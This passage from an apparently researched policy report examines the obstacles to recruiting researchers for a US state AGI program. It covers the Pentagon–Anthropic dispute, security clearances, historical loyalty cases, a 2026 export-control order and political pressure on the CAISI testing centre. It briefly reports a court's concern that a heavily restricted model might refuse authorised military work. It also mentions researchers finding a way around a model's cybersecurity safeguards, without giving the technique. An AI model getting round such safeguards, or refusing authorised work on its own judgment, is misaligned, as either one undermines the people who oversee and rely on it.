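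On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that models with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail. He also thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

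On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued in late November that the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute makes a state program look riskier than a frontier lab to a researcher who cares how the armed forces use her work. Anthropic could refuse a use on behalf of its staff. It says the label cost it billions of dollars in business, but it still held a record IPO in November. A state program would have no company to refuse the Pentagon on researchers' behalf. If the government insisted on "all lawful use" there too, researchers' only protections would be the law and their ability to resign.

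Even Anthropic's red lines allowed uses that some researchers would find hard to accept. The US military reportedly used Claude to help choose targets in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February. In June an interviewer asked Amodei whether Claude had been used in a strike on a school in Minab that killed about 120 children. He said that Anthropic did not know, but that such a use would not have crossed its red lines. A researcher in a compartmentalised program might know even less about how the military used her work.

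### What signatures and resignations reveal

Many staff at Google and OpenAI took Anthropic's side. In an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", they asked their own leaders to refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused. The organisers verified signatures but let people sign anonymously.

| Date in 2026 | Google | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | over 160 | over 40 | over 200 |
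| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 |
| 10 March | – | – | nearly 900 |

The first count comes from Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the second from a blog post, *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), and the third from Nolan. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at almost a thousand. The Decoder reports that more than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to Dean, asking for the same limits on Google's models.

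The signers were a small share of each company's staff. Google's parent, Alphabet, employed nearly 200,000 people and OpenAI an estimated 10,000 at most, so about 0.3 percent of Alphabet's staff and at least 0.9 percent of OpenAI's had signed by 28 February. But most of Alphabet's staff don't work on AI, and a state program would mainly recruit researchers. If OpenAI has 2,000 researchers and all 93 signers were among them, nearly 5 percent of its researchers had signed. People who agreed with the letter may also have kept quiet to protect their careers, so support could be much higher.

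Far fewer people resigned than signed. Nolan names only Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Others may have left without giving a reason, but there was only one known resignation for about 900 signatures, compared with roughly one for every 250 at Google in 2018.

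In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, 31 percent of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. The comparison is imperfect, because threatening to resign is much easier than resigning, and neither Google in 2018 nor OpenAI in 2026 had announced that it would build such weapons. OpenAI staff also had valuable shares to lose. Still, the gap is so large that a government should not take researchers' predictions about their own behaviour literally.

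The letter's wording limits what the signatures show about job choice. Signers asked their employers to refuse two particular uses, and some may be willing to do other military work. They also wanted to change company policy, which they could do more easily by staying than by leaving.

The low number of resignations could lead a government to underestimate how hard it would be to staff a new laboratory. The effort of changing jobs discourages people both from leaving their current lab and from joining a new one. Suppose a researcher would give up $200,000 a year to avoid working on military AI and $300,000 a year to avoid the trouble of changing jobs. If her lab signs a contract with the Pentagon, she will stay. If the government offers her the same work in a new laboratory, she will join only if the job's other attractions are worth at least $500,000 a year more to her than those of her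 current job. Objections to military uses may therefore cause few resignations after a merger or contract but keep many people from applying to a new laboratory.

### Researchers who favour defence work

Some researchers see military work as a reason to join. In the CSET survey, half of those who felt positive about Pentagon projects chose advancing the department's mission as a personal benefit, while none of those who felt negative did. One respondent's reason for taking such work was "helping protect my country and its citizens". People who favoured the work also placed more value than others did on the chance to influence the Pentagon. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, defended his company's bid in 2018 on similar grounds, arguing that Microsoft owed support to the people who defend the country and could take part in the debate about using the technology responsibly.

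Nearly 90 percent of RAND's respondents thought that military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies, according to ExecutiveGov. But fewer than 2 percent of those in Silicon Valley had served in the armed forces, compared with almost 20 percent at defence contractors, and this unfamiliarity may explain some of their unease. In the CSET survey, people who had worked on Pentagon projects were more positive about them than people who had not, though people who disliked such projects had probably avoided them.

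Interest in the work may matter more than patriotism or objections to war. Respondents to the CSET survey most often chose interesting problems as a benefit of Pentagon projects, then access to unique resources. Those who felt positive about the projects worried less about military uses than about poor funding and security clearances. A program that offered them good research and plenty of compute could probably recruit them without changing its purpose.

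Among the people who felt negative, 45 percent said that non-combat uses would make them more willing to take part. A government could try to recruit them by splitting the program into one group that studies how to keep AI under control and another that adapts models for combat. It would be hard to convince them that the two are separate, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more reliable as a weapon.

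Amodei believes that democracies need AI to defend themselves, and Anthropic worked on classified systems before any other frontier lab. But the company broke with the Pentagon over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. People who share Amodei's position would be valuable recruits, because they accept most military work and already know how to build frontier models. Congress could try to win them over by banning both uses in the law that sets up the program. If the Pentagon really doesn't intend either use, the ban would barely restrict it, though Congress would first have to define mass surveillance and decide how much human control keeps a weapon from counting as autonomous.

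## Whom do loyalty investigations and citizenship rules keep out?

Some researchers who would accept secrecy and military uses still could not join a classified program, because the United States normally gives clearances only to its own citizens. Agencies would refuse some citizens too, for example because of close relatives in China. Others would never apply because they expect a refusal or object to the questions. A government can count the people it refuses and estimate how many the citizenship rule bars, but it has no record of those who never apply, so analysts have to infer their number from protests, job applications and surveys.

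### How a security clearance works

A researcher can apply for a clearance only if an agency or contractor sponsors her for a particular job. A 1995 executive order limits clearances to citizens, although an agency can give a noncitizen with rare expertise limited access to information up to the Secret level.

The applicant fills in Standard Form 86, listing her homes and jobs over the past ten years and any foreign travel, close foreign contacts and illegal drug use over the past seven. Deliberately giving a false answer is a crime. Investigators then check records and, for a Top Secret clearance, interview the applicant and people who know her.

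Officials judge the results against 13 guidelines, which include foreign influence, debt, drug use and criminal conduct. They are supposed to weigh the whole record. Having a mother in Shanghai does not automatically disqualify an applicant, but officials will ask whether the Chinese government could use the mother to put pressure on the applicant. An applicant can therefore fail without having done anything wrong. The drug rule is stricter. An agency may not clear anyone who currently uses illegal drugs, including marijuana, even in California, where state law allows it.

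Some agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, also require a polygraph, which records signs such as pulse and sweating while a person answers questions. In 2003 the US National Academies considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, using a generous assumption about the test's accuracy. A polygraph strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag 1,598 innocent people. At those rates, testing 1,000 AI researchers to find one spy would put about 160 loyal people under suspicion, with a one-in-five chance of missing the spy.

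A Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average in 2025, though some people can start earlier on an interim clearance. That is roughly as long as the American lead over China in AI, by most estimates. According to AISI, leading AI specialists expect to wait about a week.

Agencies refuse only a few percent of the people they investigate. The share of all potential candidates who would fail is probably higher, because sponsors avoid candidates who look risky and many people who expect a refusal never apply.

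### The loyalty program and the Oppenheimer hearing

President Truman ordered loyalty checks on all federal civilian employees in March 1947. Investigators looked for signs of disloyalty, such as membership of organisations that the attorney general considered communist or subversive. Historians usually estimate that about 2,700 people were dismissed and 12,000 resigned from 1947 to 1956, or about 0.3 percent of the more than five million screened. These figures cover only people who already had government jobs, and some of those who resigned may have had other reasons to leave.

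The best evidence recorded at the time about scientists who stayed away from government work consists of warnings. Edward Condon had resigned from Los Alamos over its security rules and later became director of the National Bureau of Standards. In 1948, a congressional committee called him one of the weakest links in atomic security. Eight prominent scientists told Truman that such attacks would discourage others from working for the government. They knew the people concerned, but they were also campaigning for Condon. Neither they nor, it seems, anyone else counted how many scientists refused.

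Robert Oppenheimer's case gave scientists another reason to worry. In 1954 a three-member board held a closed hearing on his communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and 1940s, his lies to security officers during the war, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the Atomic Energy Commission agreed, four to one. The energy secretary voided the decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair.

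The part of the Oppenheimer case about the hydrogen bomb matters most for a safety-minded researcher. The government asked Oppenheimer for advice, then used that advice as evidence against him. Someone who expected to argue for delaying a dangerous AI system could reasonably fear the same treatment.

Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos protested the board's finding. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, told a House subcommittee that scientists were discouraged and felt the government was pushing them out. But the laboratory kept designing weapons, and there is no sign that large numbers left. Protest is poor evidence of how many people would turn down a job, and this also applies to the AI researchers who signed letters in 2026.

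Excluding even one scientist over suspected disloyalty can harm a country if he then works for a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, advised the US military during World War II. In 1950 the government withdrew his clearance because it believed he had been a communist in the 1930s. He tried to go to China, but American officials held him in the country for five years before letting him leave. He then led the development of China's missiles. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often exclusion leads scientists to help a rival.

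### Wen Ho Lee and the weapons laboratories

Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American citizen, worked on computer codes for nuclear weapons at Los Alamos. The laboratory dismissed him in March 1999, when investigators suspected that someone had given China the design of an American warhead. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling information but never with espionage, and he spent nine months in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him for the way the government had held him.

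Associations of Asian American academics urged scientists not to apply to the weapons laboratories. In July 2000 the *New York Times* reported that Asian and Asian American scientists were avoiding jobs there. This is better evidence than the protests of 1954 because it concerns whether people applied for real jobs.

It is still hard to say how much of the change was due to Lee's case. Congress had just ordered polygraphs for many laboratory employees and restricted visits by scientists from some countries, and the internet boom was raising pay in California. No study seems to have compared applications from Asian American and other scientists, before and after 1999, at the weapons laboratories and at similar laboratories that do little secret work. Such a comparison would be convincing because the boom could not explain a drop found only in Asian American applications to the weapons laboratories.

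The case probably applies fairly well to AI. Many of the scientists who stayed away were citizens with technical skills and good offers elsewhere, like the researchers a state AGI program would want. They were also reacting to how the government had treated someone like them, which a recruiter cannot undo with a higher salary.

### The China Initiative survey

The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to combat economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The department also prosecuted several university scientists for failing to disclose links with China, and some of those prosecutions failed.

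*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on researchers using a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent on the faculty of American universities. The Asian American Scholar Forum carried out the survey between December 2021 and March 2022.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Would like to contribute to US leadership in science and technology | 89% |
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher in the US | 72% |
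| Had thought about leaving the US | 61% |
| Wanted to avoid applying for federal grants (among those who had held one) | 45% |
| Were afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| Felt unwelcome in the US | 35% |

The answer about grants is the closest to a decision about joining a state program. Almost half of the scientists who had held federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them, though most respondents wanted to help the country. Most of those who wanted to avoid applying were afraid of making a mistake on the forms. A clearance questionnaire asks far more about a person's foreign ties than a grant application does.

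The sample is the survey's main weakness. The Forum campaigns for Asian American scholars, and people who felt threatened were probably more likely to respond. The survey had no comparison group of other scientists and no round before 2018, so it can't show how much fear the China Initiative caused. Anti-Asian violence during the pandemic may also have made respondents feel unsafe.

The same paper used the addresses on scientific publications to track departures. The number of scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. It rose faster after 2018, but the increase had started well before the China Initiative, as Chinese universities improved and offered better jobs.

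AI researchers seem to have stayed in larger numbers than the survey suggests. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 Chinese researchers at American institutions who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference in 2019. By 2025, according to KrASIA, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three had moved elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that 41 of the 87 worked for American companies and 40 were professors. Both results can be true, because Chinese-born researchers who distrust Washington may stay in the country but avoid the government, for example by working for Google, where they can do so without filling in Standard Form 86.

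### How many frontier researchers could get a clearance?

No frontier lab publishes the citizenship of its staff. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by Georgetown's CSET that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading labs at up to 70 percent but gives no source. The 11 researchers Meta named as joining its superintelligence team in 2025 were all immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025).

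*Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) reports that about 72 percent of elite AI researchers have first degrees from other countries. International students earned nearly 60 percent of AI-related PhDs at American universities over the past decade (National Security Policy Center, 2026). The foreign share of PhDs across science and engineering is lower, at a little over 40 percent (*A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, 2025), so a citizenship rule would exclude a larger share of potential recruits from an AGI program than from most government science.

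These figures measure birthplace or education, while the law looks at citizenship. Someone born in Beijing may have been an American for 20 years, and someone with a degree from Oxford may be from Ohio. The following estimate therefore needs an assumption about how many immigrants have become citizens. If f is the share of researchers born abroad without US citizenship at birth, and n is the share of those who have since become citizens, the number of citizens among 1,000 researchers is

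1,000 × [1 − f(1 − n)]

If 60 percent of the 1,000 researchers were born abroad and a third of those have become citizens, 600 of the 1,000 are citizens. The number falls to 440 if 70 percent were born abroad and only a fifth of those have become citizens. It rises to 750 if half were born abroad and half of those have become citizens.

The table uses the middle case and divides the 400 noncitizens equally between permanent residents (green card holders) and people on temporary visas. It assumes that the investigation would deter 20 percent of US-born citizens and 40 percent of naturalised ones from applying. The 40 percent figure is slightly below the share of Xie's grant holders who wanted to avoid applying again, because many naturalised researchers do not come from China. The table also assumes that agencies refuse 5 percent of US-born applicants and 20 percent of naturalised ones, who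 are more likely to have close family abroad.

| Group | Researchers | Barred | Do not apply | Refused | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-born citizens | 400 | 0 | 80 | 16 | 304 |
| Naturalised citizens | 200 | 0 | 80 | 24 | 96 |
| Permanent residents | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporary visa holders | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 160 | 40 | 400 |

In this example, the citizenship rule removes ten times as many people as refusals do, and reluctance to apply removes four times as many. A government that made its investigators more lenient would gain at most 40 researchers. It would gain more by letting noncitizens do part of the work or offering them faster citizenship.

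The losses also make the staffing problem described in earlier sections much harder. If the country has 2,000 frontier researchers, about 800 would be both able and willing to get a clearance. If a fifth of those accepted the pay, the program would have 160 people, about half of a core team of 300.

Speeding up citizenship would require Congress to act. Permanent residents usually have to wait five years to apply, and many researchers are still waiting for a green card. Kraus notes that per-country limits on green cards can keep Indian and Chinese applicants waiting for years, and that about a third of elite AI researchers come from those two countries. Even the proposed "Gold Card", which offers faster processing for $1 million, might not exempt them from those limits.

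### The June 2026 directive

Citizenship can matter even in unclassified work. Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. An unclassified AGI program under export controls could therefore employ 800 of the 1,000 researchers in the example without a licence, while only the 600 citizens would be eligible for a classified one.

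Licences are possible for the rest, but the process is slow. According to Just Security, each application covers one person, and the employer must keep that person away from the controlled work until the government decides. The policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals when the technology is on the separate list of military items.

Defence contractors and chipmakers have worked under these rules for decades, but frontier labs had little experience of them until June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to its *Statement on the US government directive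 to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it turned off both versions for all users.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same software flaws. Some observers suspected another motive because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the policy researcher Dean Ball, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery".

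*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the order. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. The firm found no precedent for using those grounds against every foreign person, including a British engineer in San Francisco.

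Harvard Law Review also doubts that using a model over the internet "releases" any technology, because a customer never sees the model's weights or source code. This objection is weaker for researchers, since staff who work directly with the weights probably receive controlled technology, if the weights are controlled at all. A more carefully written order against foreign researchers might therefore survive in court.

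For two weeks Anthropic's foreign staff could not use the company's best models, though they still had older ones. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that a second letter on 26 June exempted them from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter didn't mention Fable 5, so on paper they could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which had more safeguards. Lutnick lifted all the controls on 30 June, including those on deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique. It also promised the government earlier access to future models (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

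The episode alarmed other labs. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) repeats a report by The Information that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff the company had argued forcefully to the government for hiring the best people from anywhere. According to Just Security, officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of all American labs from frontier models but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

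Kahn reports that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, predicted the order would drive many Chinese-born researchers back to China. The controls lasted only 18 days, too short to test his prediction. But researchers who leave now have more opportunities in China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nearly 70 percent of researchers with first degrees from China were working there in 2025, more than double the share in 2019.

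The directive shows how the government might treat frontier researchers, and it makes the choice between a lab and the state less clear for noncitizens. A lab can hire them, but it cannot promise they will keep access to their own work. A merger would be riskier still, because in the example, 400 of every 1,000 staff would be ineligible for a clearance but would already know the labs' best algorithms. The program would have to make exceptions for them or send them away with that knowledge.

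### The case for screening and the wartime exceptions

Espionage against AI companies is a real danger. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked at Google, with stealing trade secrets about its AI computing systems while secretly working with companies in China. Foreign officials can also force a researcher who does not sympathise with them to help by threatening her family. One person with access to a model's weights could give away years of work, so even a small chance of theft might justify a lot of inconvenience.

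Kraus accepts that a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal secrets, but thinks labs can deter most of them with better cybersecurity and vetting. He adds that China has less to gain from copying American work now that it is close behind. Aschenbrenner would draw the opposite conclusion, because he thinks a lead of even a few months could be decisive.

Just Security proposes matching the investigation to the damage a person could do. Most staff would need only a check of immigration status and government watch lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would answer questions about their foreign contacts and travel, and the few who could copy the weights or switch off safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation. Nationality would not decide the result by itself. This approach would keep many more people than a citizenship rule would. However,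 like Nevo's plan for small guarded groups, it would protect weights better than algorithms.

Private labs may struggle to run such checks alone. California law generally gives job candidates the right to see certain background reports outside firms prepare on them, which could reveal what investigators know. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed defence, energy and intelligence agencies to work with AI companies on security, and listed help with vetting staff as an option. That help could let labs keep foreign researchers they might otherwise have to exclude.

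The Manhattan Project had to decide how to treat foreign scientists it could not replace. In 1940 army intelligence advised against employing Enrico Fermi or Leo Szilard on secret work, and wrongly described Fermi as a fascist. Fermi was legally an enemy alien until October 1942, less than two months before he achieved the first nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago. General Groves wanted to intern Szilard for the rest of the war, but the secretary of war refused. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish citizen, worked at Los Alamos after Groves waived the rule that members of the British team had to be British.

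Most of these exceptions turned out well, but one refugee did enormous damage. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had become a British citizen, reached Los Alamos because the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that it had vetted him. A ban on foreigners would have stopped him, but not Ted Hall, another spy there, who was born in New York. It would also have kept out Rotblat, the rest of the British team, and several refugees who were not yet American citizens when they joined.

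Groves made his best-known exception for an American, Oppenheimer. In July 1943 he ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared regardless of what security officers had found, because he considered him "absolutely essential to the project". Much of what they had found came up again at Oppenheimer's 1954 hearing, when the government no longer needed him. An AI researcher who joined through a similar exception would have to consider how long it would last once the program no longer needed her.

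## What does political interference do to recruitment?

A researcher who passes every background check could still lose her post because of politics. Political interference means removing staff or screening applicants because of their political views or ties, or altering or suppressing findings to suit officials. Elected officials have the right to set policy, so a president may train a model despite a safety team's warning, or close the whole program. But it is interference if his aides have the warning rewritten or dismiss the person who wrote it.

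Political interference can be hard to tell apart from legitimate secrecy, because officials sometimes have good reasons to withhold a report, for example when it would help attackers. One test is whether they made the rule for withholding reports before they knew the results. A rule that keeps all reports on cyberattacks secret is probably policy, but officials who withhold only the reports that embarrass a favoured company are probably interfering.

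### Why interference deters researchers

The most obvious risk is that the job won't last. A researcher who leaves a frontier lab may forfeit shares and move across the country, and these costs are the same whether she serves four years or four days. Suppose she forfeits $1 million in shares to take a four-year post. If she is sure of serving the full term, that is $250,000 a year. If she sees a 30 percent chance of removal at the end of each year, she can expect to serve

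1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ ≈ 2.5 years

and the shares cost her about $395,000 for each year she expects to serve.

A researcher may also keep her job but find that officials ignore her findings. Suppose she would accept up to a 60 percent pay cut if she were certain they would take her work seriously. If she values money logarithmically, that influence is worth −ln 0.4 = 0.92. If she thinks she has only a one in three chance of having it, its expected value is 0.31, which offsets a pay cut of about 26 percent.

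Finally, the job may mark a researcher as a supporter of one party. The next administration and some future employers and colleagues might then not trust her. A researcher with no interest in politics has as much reason to worry about this as a partisan, since other people will decide which side she was on.

### Evidence from the civil service

Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2021) studied how presidential elections affect departures from the US government, using personnel records of millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011. Senior career staff, who are not political appointees, left at higher rates after elections, especially at the start of a president's term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. Some less senior executives appeared to stay longer, perhaps because the departures gave them a chance of promotion.

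The data are unusually good because they record what people did, not what they said they would do. But the presidency changed party only three times in those years, so the study's millions of records cover few political shocks. Departures after an election also include people who simply disagreed with lawful new policies. AI researchers might react more strongly than the executives in the study, since they have better-paid alternatives and less reason to wait for a federal pension.

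Richardson (2019) argued that career staff learn a subject deeply only if they expect to influence decisions about it, and that giving political appointees more control weakens this incentive. In his survey of federal executives, career staff in agencies dominated by appointees were more inclined to leave and less inclined to invest in expertise. The survey is weaker evidence than the personnel records, because a dissatisfied executive may both plan to leave and describe the agency as too political.

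Richardson's argument fits a state AGI program well, because a researcher might spend two years learning how a classified model behaves and be able to use little of that knowledge elsewhere. If she expects appointees to ignore her, she has less reason to learn it. However, both studies concern people already in government, and neither measures how many outsiders decided not to apply.

### A new name and a new purpose

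The closest American case is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's small AI-testing centre. It began in November 2023, under President Joe Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, complaining in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

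Under the new plan, the centre would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It would also compare American and foreign AI, and oppose foreign regulation it considered burdensome. Lutnick was entitled to make these changes, so they are not interference. They could still put off a researcher who had joined to study dangers that nobody can yet demonstrate, such as an AI system escaping human control.

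The centre changed its name again in 2026, when the administration replaced "AI" with "super intelligence". Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists almost the same tasks on its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page as it did in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". A third name in three years probably matters little to the daily work, but it makes the centre harder to describe as a stable employer.

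### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead the centre. He was the kind of recruit a state AGI program would want. According to Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, Burns gave up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job.

Accounts of Burns's departure differ. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report that he started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. One source added that some senior White House figures had not known in advance that he had been chosen.

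Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder account. Burns was still completing the hiring process when the Commerce Department selected Chris Fall, a scientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

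The two accounts disagree about whether Burns had taken up the post and who made the decision. Neither mentions any fault in his work, and four days would hardly have been long enough to find one. If the Post's sources are right, officials interfered by removing him over his ties to a company they disliked. If the department simply preferred Fall, it managed the appointment badly. A researcher considering a similar move would see much the same danger either way, because Burns had already made most of the sacrifices involved in changing jobs.

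Fall held the post for three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July without giving a reason, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A department official said the appointment had always been temporary, although the April announcement that Mitchell quotes called Fall simply the "next Director". In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) wrote that public reporting indicated the White House had ousted both men, and asked why. Fall's departure shows that the post was unstable, but there isn't enough evidence to conclude that he left because of politics.

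Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as the centre's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still had none in early November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

### The end of public reports

In June 2026, administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on the models it tested. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the order came amid concern about models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The pause was to last while agencies carried out a new executive order, and the centre was expected to keep testing internally.

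The executive order set up a separate, classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to a letter from Republican senator Budd (2026), the director of the National Security Agency would decide when to share those assessments with AI developers and researchers. Budd accepted the need to protect secrets, but asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible. He argued that the centre's work helped outside researchers and warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

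A general pause for security reasons looks more like policy than interference, because it applies whatever the tests find. But the pause was not complete. NIST (2026) released the centre's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the British institute, followed six days later. It found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5.

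Both assessments found a Chinese model behind American ones. That may be because Chinese models anyone can download pose different security problems from unreleased American ones, but the finding also suits an administration that wants to show America is ahead. Khanna raised a further doubt, citing press reports that recent evaluations no longer included findings on whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party propaganda. Under the administration's own AI plan, the centre was supposed to study this and, where appropriate, publish the results. Officials may have judged propaganda less urgent than cyberattacks.

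In November, ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. No one quoted in the report said officials had changed a finding. Even so, a researcher who joined partly to inform the public would have lost that part of the job within months. The pause would matter less to someone who expected classified work, as a recruit to a state AGI program probably would.

### Would working closer to the White House help?

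On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeated a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

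There is a good case for such a move. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how little influence the centre had on the June decision to restrict Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Fall was briefed on what the models could do, and his staff seem to have tested one of them days before it went offline. But cabinet members, White House aides and business leaders with access to the president largely determined the outcome. A researcher might accept less independence if the people making such decisions read her work.

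Closer ties could also bring money. Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million government loan, which raises the centre's funding to about $15 million a year and makes the British budget almost six times as large. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff.

The centre's superiors could have a stake in its findings. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften results to please the technology industry. Gizmodo reports that Cairncross was one of the officials who told the centre to stop publishing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that in June he was in a dispute with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over who should lead the response to advanced AI. Staff who report to Cairncross could gain or lose influence depending on how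 he fares in such disputes. If he left, they might need someone else to protect them.

The move would appeal to researchers who want to advise decision-makers in private, but put off those who want to give the public an independent view.

### How much CAISSI reveals about recruitment

The centre has lost staff, but not all its talent. Before Fall's resignation, Transformer reported that many people considered the centre's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. That staff included Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, where he worked on making AI systems follow human intentions. Some people will evidently stay in a politically exposed office if they think the work is important enough.

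There appear to be no public figures on how many people applied before and after April 2026, so the effect on applications is as hard to measure as it was after Wen Ho Lee's case. Directors are also more exposed to politics than ordinary researchers. But the AI research community is small, and many of the people a government would approach know someone who has worked at Anthropic. Suppose 500 of 2,000 suitable researchers had worked for a company the White House distrusted. If they all concluded that this would count against them, the program would lose a quarter of its candidates before it made any offers.

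A state AGI program would have far more money than CAISI and would matter more to the president. He would have more reason to protect its staff from petty disputes, but also more reason to choose people he considered loyal.

### Asking applicants about the president's priorities

Interference can also begin with the application form. In May 2025 the US Office of Personnel Management introduced four short essay questions for most federal jobs. One asked how applicants would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities, and invited them to name one or two that mattered to them.

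The administration presented the questions as a way to find capable people committed to public service, but critics called this one a loyalty test. The personnel agency later told agencies not to reject applicants who left the essays blank. Three unions sued in November 2025, arguing that the question violated the free speech of applicants for career jobs by pressing them to express political support.

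Asking a political appointee about policy is reasonable, because the job is to carry out the president's program. It is harder to justify asking someone who will measure whether a model can design a virus. Making the question optional solves only part of the problem, because a blank answer also hints at the applicant's views. If half of 100 applicants support the president, and 80 percent of supporters answer but only 20 percent of the others do, then 40 of the 50 people who leave the question blank don't support him. A manager who wanted to screen for loyalty could do fairly well by ignoring applications that leave it blank.

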